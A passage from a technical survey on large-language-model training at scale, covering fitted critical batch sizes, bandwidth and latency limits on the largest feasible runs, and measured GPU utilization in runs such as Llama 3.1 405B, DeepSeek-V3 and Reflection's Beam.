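N is the number of parameters, B is the batch size in tokens, S is the number of steps, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch reduces the b term but increases the c term because it leaves fewer steps. The best batch size balances the two terms. It grows with the amount of data but doesn't depend on model size.

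Schaipp estimates that batches from about half to about twice the optimal size waste at most 5% of compute. His formula alone didn't predict losses accurately enough to show this, so he fitted a separate curve for each combination of model size and data.

Some runs also break the rule that larger batches need more data. Many developers now hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant rate and found that large batches needed more data than small ones to reach a high loss but less to reach a low one. Below a certain batch size, a model could not reach a given loss at all.

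Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, which probably explains part of the crossing. At a fixed rate, noise from small batches keeps disturbing the weights and eventually prevents further progress. Lowering the rate at the end of training reduces that noise, so their result may not hold for a complete run.

The best batch size can also depend on how developers measure performance. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which studies models of user behaviour rather than language, reports a critical batch size of about 570 examples for the loss but only about a third of that for measures of how well a model ranks its top predictions. The language model experiments described here mostly measure the loss, so they may miss similar differences when developers measure what a model can do.

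### Why the limit follows the amount of data

A larger model usually trains on more data, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues separated them by training models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 512 tokens, with batches of up to 16,384 sequences. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, so they didn't have to decide in advance how long each run would last.

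The critical batch size grew when model size and data increased together. With data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, it barely changed as the model grew, scaling as N^0.087, where N is the number of parameters. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it scaled as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. At these rates, four times as much data raises the critical batch size by a factor of 1.9, while four times as many parameters raises it by a factor of only 1.13.

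Bergsma and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, 0.462, using a different method. They trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero over each run, as developers commonly do. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to estimate how much data the model would need to reach a target loss. In their runs, the optimal batch size also grew with data, but more slowly, as D^0.383.

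There are theoretical reasons to expect both results. Widening a network adds parameters to both the numerator and the denominator of the noise scale, so their number largely cancels out. Zhang and colleagues also point out that very wide networks follow almost the same path through training regardless of width, if the weights and learning rates are scaled suitably. If this is true at every batch size, widening the network further can't change the point at which larger batches stop helping.

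The amount of data affects the useful batch size because a longer run can correct smaller errors in the weights, and noise in each update interferes with those corrections. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple regression model that the best ratio of learning rate to batch size falls as the amount of data grows. A developer could lower the ratio by reducing the learning rate or enlarging the batch. Both have the same effect on noise, but enlarging the batch also reduces the number of steps.

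In the older view, the critical batch size depends on the loss. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose as the loss fell, and that models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) then fitted the critical batch size as a function of loss alone.

Within one run, it is hard to tell whether the critical batch size depends on the loss or on the amount of training data, because the loss falls as the model sees more data. If it depended on the loss, a small model trained on a lot of data would have the same critical batch size as a large model that reached the same loss with less data. Bergsma and colleagues found that a single curve relating critical batch size to loss doesn't fit all their models, while a curve relating it to the amount of data fits them reasonably well.

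This gives a developer who wants to finish training quickly a reason to train a smaller model on more text. In one large-batch comparison, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, taking both compute and training time into account.

### Estimates for a frontier-sized run

Zhang and colleagues fit the critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data. Bergsma and colleagues take both D and the result to be in tokens. That reading gives about 36 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. But Zhang and colleagues' own forecasts, such as 2,833 sequences for 30 billion tokens, match the formula only if D is in millions of tokens and the result is in sequences of 512 tokens. With those units, the critical batch size for Llama 3.1 405B is 27 to 28 million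 tokens.

The table compares this with other fits, all evaluated at 15.6 trillion tokens. Schaipp's comparison of published formulas also includes the optimal batch sizes from Li and colleagues' Step Law (2025) and DeepSeek's first large language model (2024). He rewrote DeepSeek's formula in terms of data instead of compute.

| Fit | What it estimates | Million tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch that needs 20% more data | 27–28 |
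| Bergsma and colleagues | Batch that needs 100% more data | 120 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal batch | 7 |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | Optimal batch | 20 |
| DeepSeek | Optimal batch | 103 |

The two estimates of the critical batch size agree well under the same definition, since a fifth of Bergsma's 120 million is 24 million, close to Zhang's figure. The estimates of the optimal batch size differ by a factor of 15, though some agree reasonably well at the scales where researchers fitted them.

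All of these figures are large extrapolations. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 630 times as much data as the longest run behind Zhang's formula, and it has over 1,300 times as many parameters as the model in those runs. Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes on up to about 140 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Llama's data. Including their larger runs in the fit raises their exponent to between 0.49 and 0.53, which would put Llama's critical batch size above 120 million.

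Taken at face value, the fits suggest that Llama's batches of 16.8 million tokens made it use 12 to 15% more data than the minimum. This loss is modest, which weakens Nesov's argument that Llama's batch was probably too large. Of the four estimates of the optimal batch, Bergsma's is less than half the size of Llama's batch, and the other three are larger than Llama's.

The same fits suggest that DeepSeek-V3, which trained on roughly the same amount of data in batches of 63 million tokens, needed about 45 to 55% more data than the minimum. Its cluster didn't require batches that large, so either DeepSeek chose to use much more data in order to train faster, or formulas from small dense models underestimate how large a batch can grow before it wastes data in a large sparse model.

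The loss could be much greater for Nesov's two hypothetical clusters, which have about 80 times the compute of Meta's. If the model and its data each grew about ninefold, the run would need at least 140 trillion tokens, and Bergsma's formula would give a critical batch size of about 330 million:

- **B200s in domains of 72** have a floor of 57 million tokens. The run would need 17% more data than the minimum, so about 85% of delivered compute would be effective.
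- **H100s in servers of 8** have a floor of 1.2 billion tokens. The run would need more than four and a half times the minimum data, so only about 21% would be effective.

These estimates assume that the developer doesn't split sequences across servers. Splitting them would lower the second floor. The estimates also apply the formula to a thousand times as much data as Bergsma's main comparisons used. The gap between the clusters would still be large even if the true critical batch size were several times higher.

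### Growing the batch during training

The critical batch size rises during a run. Early on, the model learns common patterns, and the gradients from most batches point in the same direction. Later, the remaining improvements are smaller but the noise is not, so the optimizer needs more text per step to find them. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more over a run.

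Merrill and colleagues measured this growth in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies of each model from different points in training and trained each copy on 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. For each copy, the critical batch size was the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. It started near zero, grew quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, for both models.

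They then trained the 1-billion-parameter model again, doubling its batch twice as the limit rose, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. Using the final batch size from the beginning would have cut steps by 75%, but starting smaller kept the batch within the measured limit throughout training.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar schedule on a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen3 family. They increased the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing it every 125 billion tokens. The training loss stayed below that of a run with a fixed batch of 4 million tokens. The two schedules have similar average batch sizes, so the timing seems to matter as well as the size.

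This method, called batch warmup, conflicts with the batch floor early in a run. If a cluster needs 16 million tokens per step to keep its GPUs busy and the run starts with 4 million, only a quarter of the GPUs can work at full efficiency unless more of them share each sequence. The loss is small if the batch grows quickly. Llama 3.1 405B trained at its full batch size for more than 80% of its tokens.

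If the limit levels off at 17 million tokens, as the OLMo measurements suggest, it may not keep growing with data as the power laws predict for larger runs. Merrill and colleagues couldn't say whether the two findings are compatible. Their method may cause some of the levelling off, because the loss jumps whenever the batch size changes, and a 2-billion-token test lasts only about 120 steps at 17 million tokens per batch. Runs with larger batches might catch up in a longer test.

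### Learning rates and optimizers

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a larger step, so developers normally raise the learning rate along with the batch size. If they don't, large batches can look more wasteful than they are. With plain gradient descent, the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size until the batch approaches the noise scale. A common rule for Adam is to scale the rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the rate.

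Raising the learning rate too far makes training unstable. Bergsma and colleagues therefore recommend increasing weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, in proportion to the batch size. In their test on the 610-million-parameter model, this gave a lower loss at six of eight batch sizes than retuning the learning rate did. The proportional rule also stops working beyond the critical batch size.

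Better tuning and new optimizers can make large batches usable without raising the underlying limit. Google originally trained BERT, an early language model, mostly with batches of 65,000 tokens. The LAMB optimizer later made batches of about 4 million tokens usable, which greatly shortened training, but its developers saw no further speed-up from increasing batches from 8.4 million tokens to 16.8 million. The critical batch size for that amount of data is about 12 million tokens by Bergsma's formula, so LAMB seems to have let BERT use larger batches that were already below the limit.

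Muon, a newer optimizer, may raise this limit on batch size. It processes the update for each weight matrix as a whole so that a few directions don't dominate it. Schaipp cites Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) as showing that Muon allows larger batches than AdamW, the usual version of Adam.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured the effect of batch size directly, using a variant of Muon to train a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion tokens. Batches ranged from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, each with its best learning rate. The final loss varied by only 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 across the full range. The best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.56, close to the square-root rule.

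Bergsma's fit for AdamW predicts that, at a batch size of about 0.8 million tokens, a run with this much data would already need 20% more. Bergsma's 610-million-parameter runs used text from the same dataset and a similar number of tokens as the Muon experiment. Increasing their batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised the loss by 0.029, about seven times as much as in the Muon experiment. The studies used different models and training setups, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It also provides little evidence about batches of 50 or 100 million tokens, because the Muon experiment stopped at 2 million without reaching a clear limit.

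### Sparse and frontier models

Mixture-of-experts models might be trainable with larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so in a batch of 63 million tokens, the average expert processes only about 2 million. Its gradients are noisier than they would be if it processed the whole batch. But the attention layers still process every token, so the batch size limit for the whole model probably wouldn't rise 32-fold.

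The available experiments don't establish how much sparsity affects the critical batch size. The Muon study varied sparsity over a 32-fold range and found that the best learning rate barely changed, but it didn't test how the critical batch size changed. DeepSeek and SK Telecom both chose batches of more than 60 million tokens for sparse models. This is consistent with sparse models having a higher critical batch size, but it isn't strong evidence, because large batches also made their hardware more efficient.

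The largest model with a measured critical batch size in any of these studies is the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which is less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A frontier developer could measure the limit for its own model with relatively little compute. For Llama, a 2-billion-token test like those on OLMo would use about 0.013% of the tokens in the full run. But at 63 million tokens per batch, such a test would last only 32 steps, so testing the batch sizes that large clusters need would require considerably longer runs.

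## How large a run can grow before data movement dominates

Larger clusters usually train larger models, which have wider layers to split and are trained on more text, so the limits on a cluster shift as the run grows. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined bandwidth, latency and the critical batch size in a single mathematical model to estimate the largest run a developer could finish in three months. They forecast that utilization would start to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on H100 servers, and that latency would stop growth altogether at around 10^31 FLOP. The largest known run at the time had taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

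The size of a training run is limited because the arithmetic grows faster than the opportunities to divide it among chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022. A model with twice as many parameters then needs twice as many tokens and four times as much arithmetic. If the batch size stays the same, the arithmetic in each step doubles, and so does the number of steps, which have to run one after another. Finishing in the same three months takes four times as many chips, so each chip gets half as much work per step.

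### The smallest useful piece of work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model therefore starts from the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy. They treat the eight GPUs of a server as one large chip, because the links between servers are the slowest. Each server holds a d' × d' slice of a weight matrix and multiplies it by b' tokens at a time. C is the server's peak FLOP/s, and W and M are its scale-out and memory bandwidths in bytes per second. Each number takes up 2 bytes.

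- **Size of the slice.** For each group of b' tokens, the server performs six multiplications in the forward and backward passes, or 12 · d'² · b' FLOP. It also takes part in four all-reduces, which bring in 16 · d' · b' bytes. The arithmetic takes as long as the transfer when **d' = 4C / 3W**.
- **Number of tokens.** Each group of tokens adds to the gradient of every weight in the slice, so the server has to read the running total from memory and write it back. This takes as long as the arithmetic when **b' = 2C / M**.

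For eight H100s, C is 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, W is 400 GB/s and M is 26.8 TB/s. These values give a slice of about 26,400 by 26,400 (d' by d') and groups of 591 tokens (b'). Multiplying the slice by one group takes τ = 2 · d'² · b' / C, or about 104 microseconds.

The next step is to count how many servers can have a piece this large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give each of the model's L layers its own pipeline stage and send 2L microbatches through each copy of the model, enough for a zero-bubble schedule. With a batch of b tokens and N_p parameters, the number of servers is:

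**N = b · N_p / (4L · d'² · b')**

The number of pipeline stages cancels out, as it does in the batch floor. Depth still matters because a deeper model with the same number of parameters has narrower layers, which yield fewer slices.

Over a training time of t seconds, these servers can perform N · C · t FLOP. The model needs 6 × N_p × 20N_p, or 120 · N_p². Setting the two equal and solving for the total compute T gives:

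**T = (1/480) · (b/L · t/τ)²**

Training compute can grow with the square of the batch size because a larger batch makes it possible to train a larger model. If the batch doubles, each step has twice as many pieces of work to distribute among GPUs, so developers can train a model twice as large in the same time, which takes four times the compute.

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months (7.9 million seconds), the limit is 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP. The model would have about 13 trillion parameters, and training it would use about 300,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s running at peak speed. Each layer would be spread over about 90 servers, and the cluster would hold 34 copies of the model.

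Substituting the formulas for d' and b' shows that the limit is proportional to W⁴ · M² / C⁴, so doubling a chip's speed without improving its memory or network lowers the limit by a factor of 16. This is why Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find a lower limit for the H100 than for its predecessor, the A100 (3 × 10^28). The H100 is about three times as fast but has only twice the network bandwidth. An H100 cluster still does more work than an A100 cluster of the same size, but its GPUs start waiting for data at a smaller run size.

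### Simulated limits

The closed form leaves out many details, such as the several levels of memory inside a GPU, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide each run. The simulator increases the batch size and the number of layers as the run grows. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a dense model has almost 600 layers and a batch of about 27 million tokens, which is close to the same number of tokens per layer as a 100-layer model with a batch of 4 million.

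The table gives the training run size at which utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Every row except the first describes hypothetical networks.

| H100 cluster | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
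| NVLink speed and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

For dense models, extending NVLink to the whole cluster raises the limit on run size 20-fold, and cutting latency alone raises it fivefold. Doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because when only one bottleneck is removed, the other soon limits the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in latency may be the most developers can get without a fundamentally different technology.

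Assumptions about batch size matter even more. By default, the critical batch size in the simulator grows as the sixth root of training compute, based on a theoretical argument about how batch size depends on the loss. In DeepSeek's 2024 fit, batch size grows roughly as the cube root of compute. That rule raises the limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, with batches of billions of tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this result rather optimistic.

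The effect is so large because larger runs allow larger batches, which allow still larger runs. If the ratio of batch size to number of layers grows as T^α from a reference run, the closed form raises the gap between that run and the limit to the power 1/(1 − 2α). With α at 0.2, a 1,000-fold gap becomes 100,000-fold. If α reached 0.5, there would be no limit.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article that accompanied the paper, tried a rule between these two, Zhang and colleagues' D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data. This raised the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The rule seems a better guide than the other two because it comes from experiments that isolated the effect of data, but it is still a large extrapolation.

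A developer could also raise the limit by making models wider and shallower. In the closed-form expression, halving the number of layers quadruples the limit. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a shallower model would lose, so they inferred the usual depth from the models trained for the Chinchilla study.

The simulator also shows that the limit can be far above what anyone would pay for. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) simulated training on the GTX 580, the gaming GPU used for a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. They found that a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would have been possible at good utilization, but would have required 16 million GPUs costing about $5 billion.

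### When more chips stop helping

Beyond a bandwidth limit, a developer with enough money can still speed up training by adding GPUs, but each added GPU helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would then do about five times as much work per second.

A latency limit is different because it comes from operations that have to happen in sequence. Even a network with unlimited bandwidth takes time to deliver the first byte, and a GPU takes time to start a multiplication. Once these delays take up the whole training step, adding GPUs lowers utilization proportionally without making training faster.

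Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that a matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. They add a similar allowance for the network and assume a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication. This delay hardly affects current runs, where a multiplication typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

To find the point where utilization starts to fall, they set τ in the formula to 9 microseconds instead of the H100 server's 104. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, regardless of bandwidth.

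A developer who ignored utilization could train a larger model, up to what Epoch AI calls the "latency wall." Each layer requires four sequential multiplications, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months would allow 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run would cover 8.8 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

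The wall allows nine times as much training compute as the efficient latency limit. Keeping every GPU busy requires 2L microbatches in the pipeline, so each GPU performs 12L multiplications in a row per step instead of 4L. Letting GPUs sit idle some of the time makes steps three times as fast, so the model can be three times as large and use nine times the compute.

### The same calculation for a 72-GPU rack

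Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published limits for eight-GPU servers but not for 72-GPU racks. The new estimate below applies their closed-form formula to NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, treating the rack as one large chip. For each GPU, it uses 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 100 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth.

1. **Rack totals.** Multiplying by 72 gives C = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, M = 576 TB/s and W = 7.2 TB/s.
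2. **Size of the slice.** d' = 4C / 3W = 33,300.
3. **Number of tokens.** b' = 2C / M = 625.
4. **Time per multiplication.** τ = 2 · d'² · b' / C = 7.7 microseconds.
5. **Largest efficient run.** With 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, T = (1/480) × (40,000 × 7.9 × 10^6 / 7.7 × 10^-6)², or about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

This bandwidth limit is about 180 times as high as the one for H100 servers. A factor of 81 comes from having nine times as many GPUs in the domain. Since compute, memory and network bandwidth all grow with the number of GPUs, the smallest useful slice stays the same size. Nine times as many GPUs work on it, so each multiplication takes a ninth of the time, and the limit is inversely proportional to the square of that time. The remaining factor of about 2 comes from differences between the chips and their networks.

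The smallest useful multiplication takes 7.7 microseconds, less than the 9-microsecond delay, so latency would be the tighter limit, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. By this estimate, scale-up domains larger than 72-GPU racks would do little to allow larger runs unless latency also falls.

Treating the rack as a single chip is reasonable only if NVLink is fast enough not to limit computation inside it. Splitting the slice into an 8-by-9 grid gives each GPU a piece of about 4,200 by 3,700. For one GPU with 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the formula for d' gives a minimum of about 3,700, so the rack just meets this condition.

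Racks might also avoid the memory limit. If a GPU can keep its share of the weights and gradients in its on-chip memory, it doesn't have to reread them for every group of tokens, so groups can shrink to 16 tokens. By the paper's test, this would require about 123 MB of on-chip memory per GPU, almost exactly the amount Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count for an H100. If the data fits, the bandwidth limit rises more than a thousandfold, but latency still stops efficient growth at 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

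A run of 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP would need almost 180 million GPUs running at peak speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even a 10^30 FLOP run would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### How much the assumptions matter

The formula squares the batch size, the number of layers and the time per multiplication, so modest changes in the assumptions can move the limit by orders of magnitude. The table shows the recalculated limit for both systems as the listed assumptions change, using the lower of the bandwidth and latency limits.

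| Assumptions | H100 servers (FLOP) | GB300 racks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 5 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Six months of training | 8 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^31 |
| 40 tokens per parameter | 1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^30 |
| 50 microseconds of latency | 2 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^28 |
| Whole sequences of 8,192 tokens | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Whole sequences and a batch of 63 million | 2 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^30 |

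Batch size is the most obviously outdated assumption in the baseline. Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of batch size to layers was more than three times the baseline, which would raise the limit elevenfold. DeepSeek-V3's batch was larger still, at 63 million tokens. A run at the baseline limit for H100 servers would train on about 250 trillion tokens. Bergsma's fit suggests that, at that scale, training with a 63-million-token batch would take only about 14% more data than the minimum.

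**Splitting sequences** works in the opposite direction. The model assigns each server 591 tokens at a time, which splits an 8,192-token sequence across about 14 servers, but it omits the extra attention traffic this creates. If each server had to process a whole sequence, its share would be 14 times as large and the limit would fall by a factor of almost 200.

Nesov counts in whole sequences, and so predicts trouble for much smaller runs. The effects of counting whole sequences and using a modern batch size roughly cancel out, so the original forecast of 2 × 10^28 for H100 servers may still be about right, partly by luck.

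Latency could be much higher than 9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite about 10 microseconds for an NVLink all-reduce within one server, before counting the multiplication itself. They intend their figure to be optimistic, for a well-designed network. On many current networks, latency also grows with the number of servers involved. At 50 microseconds, the GB300 rack would lose most of its advantage over an H100 server with the same batch size.

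**Data per parameter** matters less. The limit is inversely proportional to tokens per parameter, so Llama's ratio of about 39 roughly halves it. More data also raises the critical batch size, which would offset part of the reduction. Developers could raise the limit by training on fewer tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the model would be worse for the same compute.

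The compute limit also grows with the square of the run's duration, so a six-month run can use four times as much compute as a three-month run. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because chips and training methods improve in the meantime and a model trained for longer would be outdated on release.

The limit for **sparse models** is less certain. In the closed form, a model in which each token uses one of E experts has 1/E the limit of a dense model with the same number of parameters and the same batch size, because it does less arithmetic. Its limit is higher than the dense model's only if sparsity lets the batch grow faster than the square root of E. The simulator assumes that the batch grows exactly as the square root of E, which experiments have not yet confirmed.

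Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that GPUs never fail and always run at the same speed. They expect failures in clusters of a million GPUs to be difficult but probably manageable. Leaving failures out makes the forecasts optimistic.

### Epoch AI's latency estimate for 2030

In a separate 2024 analysis of whether training could keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP. It expected power and chip supply to stop growth sooner, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

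Epoch AI's calculation includes more delay per layer. It counts four matrix multiplications per layer in each of the two passes. Within a server, each takes 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the multiplication and 9.2 for the all-reduce. The total is about 110 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 in the paper. Rounding up to 120 microseconds, Epoch AI finds that a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

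Communication between servers lowers the cap on run size. In a tree-shaped network, the delay of an all-reduce grows with the logarithm of the number of servers. Epoch AI considers a cluster of 300 million H100s in which each all-reduce involves 16 servers. Each multiplication then takes about 50 microseconds and each layer about 400, which reduces the largest nine-month run to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Larger scale-up domains would shorten this delay, because fewer of them would have to take part in each all-reduce.

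Epoch AI's range overlaps with the limit of 2 × 10^31 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI used their measurement of the delay within a GPU. Epoch AI also assumed longer delays and deeper models than they did, but offset these by assuming batches 15 times as large and runs three times as long. The limit for a three-month run would be considerably lower.

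In the article that accompanied the paper later in 2024, Epoch AI kept 2 × 10^31 as its main figure for the wall on three-month runs, but put it at about 7 × 10^31 if batches grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. Going beyond that would take faster batch growth, shallower models or lower latency. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since 2017.

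### Where the largest runs stand

The largest reported run is about a twentieth of the limit for H100 servers. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.2-fold per year. Two years of such growth from 5 × 10^25 gives about 9 × 10^26, so the estimate is almost exactly on trend.

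Not every leading model is that large. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Discussing that figure in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. These totals can include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model doesn't cover.

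At 4.2-fold growth per year, runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about two years, but by then developers will train on racks rather than eight-GPU servers. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could supply roughly 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months.

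Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a larger hypothetical cluster of 51,000 GB200 NVL72 racks, which could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization. This exceeds the baseline limit for H100 servers but is only about 2% of the limit for GB300 racks. A developer would probably have to use batches well above 4 million tokens, as published runs already do, or divide sequences among racks.

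## What measured runs show about utilization

At sizes far below the theoretical limits, utilization depends only partly on the number of GPUs. It can depend just as much on how a developer divides the work, which communication software the developer uses and how often hardware fails.

### Adding GPUs to the same model

For *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on up to 2,048 H100s in eight-GPU servers. In their first test, every GPU processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, so the batch grew with the cluster. They used fully sharded data parallelism and didn't split the layers.

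Up to 128 GPUs, most of the communication overlapped with computation. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, but power draw per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 watts to 620. GPUs that spent much of their time waiting therefore used almost as much electricity as busy ones.

The bandwidth test for data parallelism wouldn't have predicted this loss, since each GPU had 8,192 tokens per step, more than three times the 2,475 that an H100 needs at full speed. The test assumes full network bandwidth, which these GPUs didn't get because NVIDIA's communication library gathers weights by passing them around a ring, so fixed delays add up as the cluster grows.

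Tensor parallelism shortens the ring because fewer GPUs hold the same slice of the model. Adding it on 2,048 GPUs raised throughput by 53%, which would bring each GPU back to about 96% of its speed in the unsplit 128-GPU run. Most of the 37% loss therefore came from a layout that didn't suit the larger cluster.

In a second test, Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens, and chose the best layout for each cluster size. Utilization fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, so sixteen times as many GPUs trained the model at most six times as fast. With 256 GPUs, the batch came to only 512 tokens per GPU. A batch of 16.8 million tokens would reach the same ratio on about 33,000 GPUs.

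They also tried context parallelism on the 4,096-token sequences and found it less efficient than tensor parallelism. This weakens the case for splitting short sequences to shrink the minimum batch. Their model is unfavourable to context parallelism, though, because its keys and values are as wide as its activations, while in Llama 3.1 405B they are a sixteenth as wide as the activations.

Moving from A100s to H100s also lowered utilization, from 60% to 41% with the best layout for each, because bandwidth had grown less than arithmetic speed. Each H100 still did about 2.2 times as much work as an A100.

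These figures exclude the extra data that large batches need. In the first test, the batch grew from 1 million tokens on 128 GPUs to 17 million on 2,048. For a run of about 2 trillion tokens, Bergsma's fit gives a critical batch size of about 46 million tokens, so the larger batch would need about a third more data to reach the same loss. Sixteen times as many GPUs would process text 10 times as fast but reach that loss only about 7.5 times as fast. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, captures both the lower throughput per GPU and the extra data because it times each run until the model reaches a set quality.

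### Runs on thousands of GPUs

Meta lost much less when it doubled its cluster for Llama 3.1 405B. Utilization fell from 43% to 41%, so twice as many GPUs trained the model 1.9 times as fast. Utilization was 38% in the long-sequence phase, when Meta added context parallelism. This model needs almost 60 times as much arithmetic per token as a 7-billion-parameter one, so fixed delays matter less.

Mixture-of-experts models trained since then have generally had lower utilization. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, each GPU averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 35% of its 16-bit peak.

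ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a test on a 352-billion-parameter model in which utilization fell from 32.5% to 27.9% as ByteDance added GPUs and kept the batch size fixed. At every cluster size, ByteDance's software ran 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training framework. The choice of software therefore affected utilization much more than the added GPUs did.

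The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, is one of the most detailed recent accounts of a training run. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks. Utilization was 21% in steady state but averaged 18% because the cluster ran slowly after each restart.

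Those averages exclude the time when training was stopped and the steps that Reflection repeated after failures. Goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that count towards the final model, was 77%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak for the whole period. The 6-FLOP rule gives a similar result of about 13%, since the model needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the GPUs could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 in 21.9 days.

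Large scale-up domains therefore don't guarantee high utilization. But a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each of Beam's GPUs at 21% utilization did slightly more arithmetic per second than each of Llama's at 41%.

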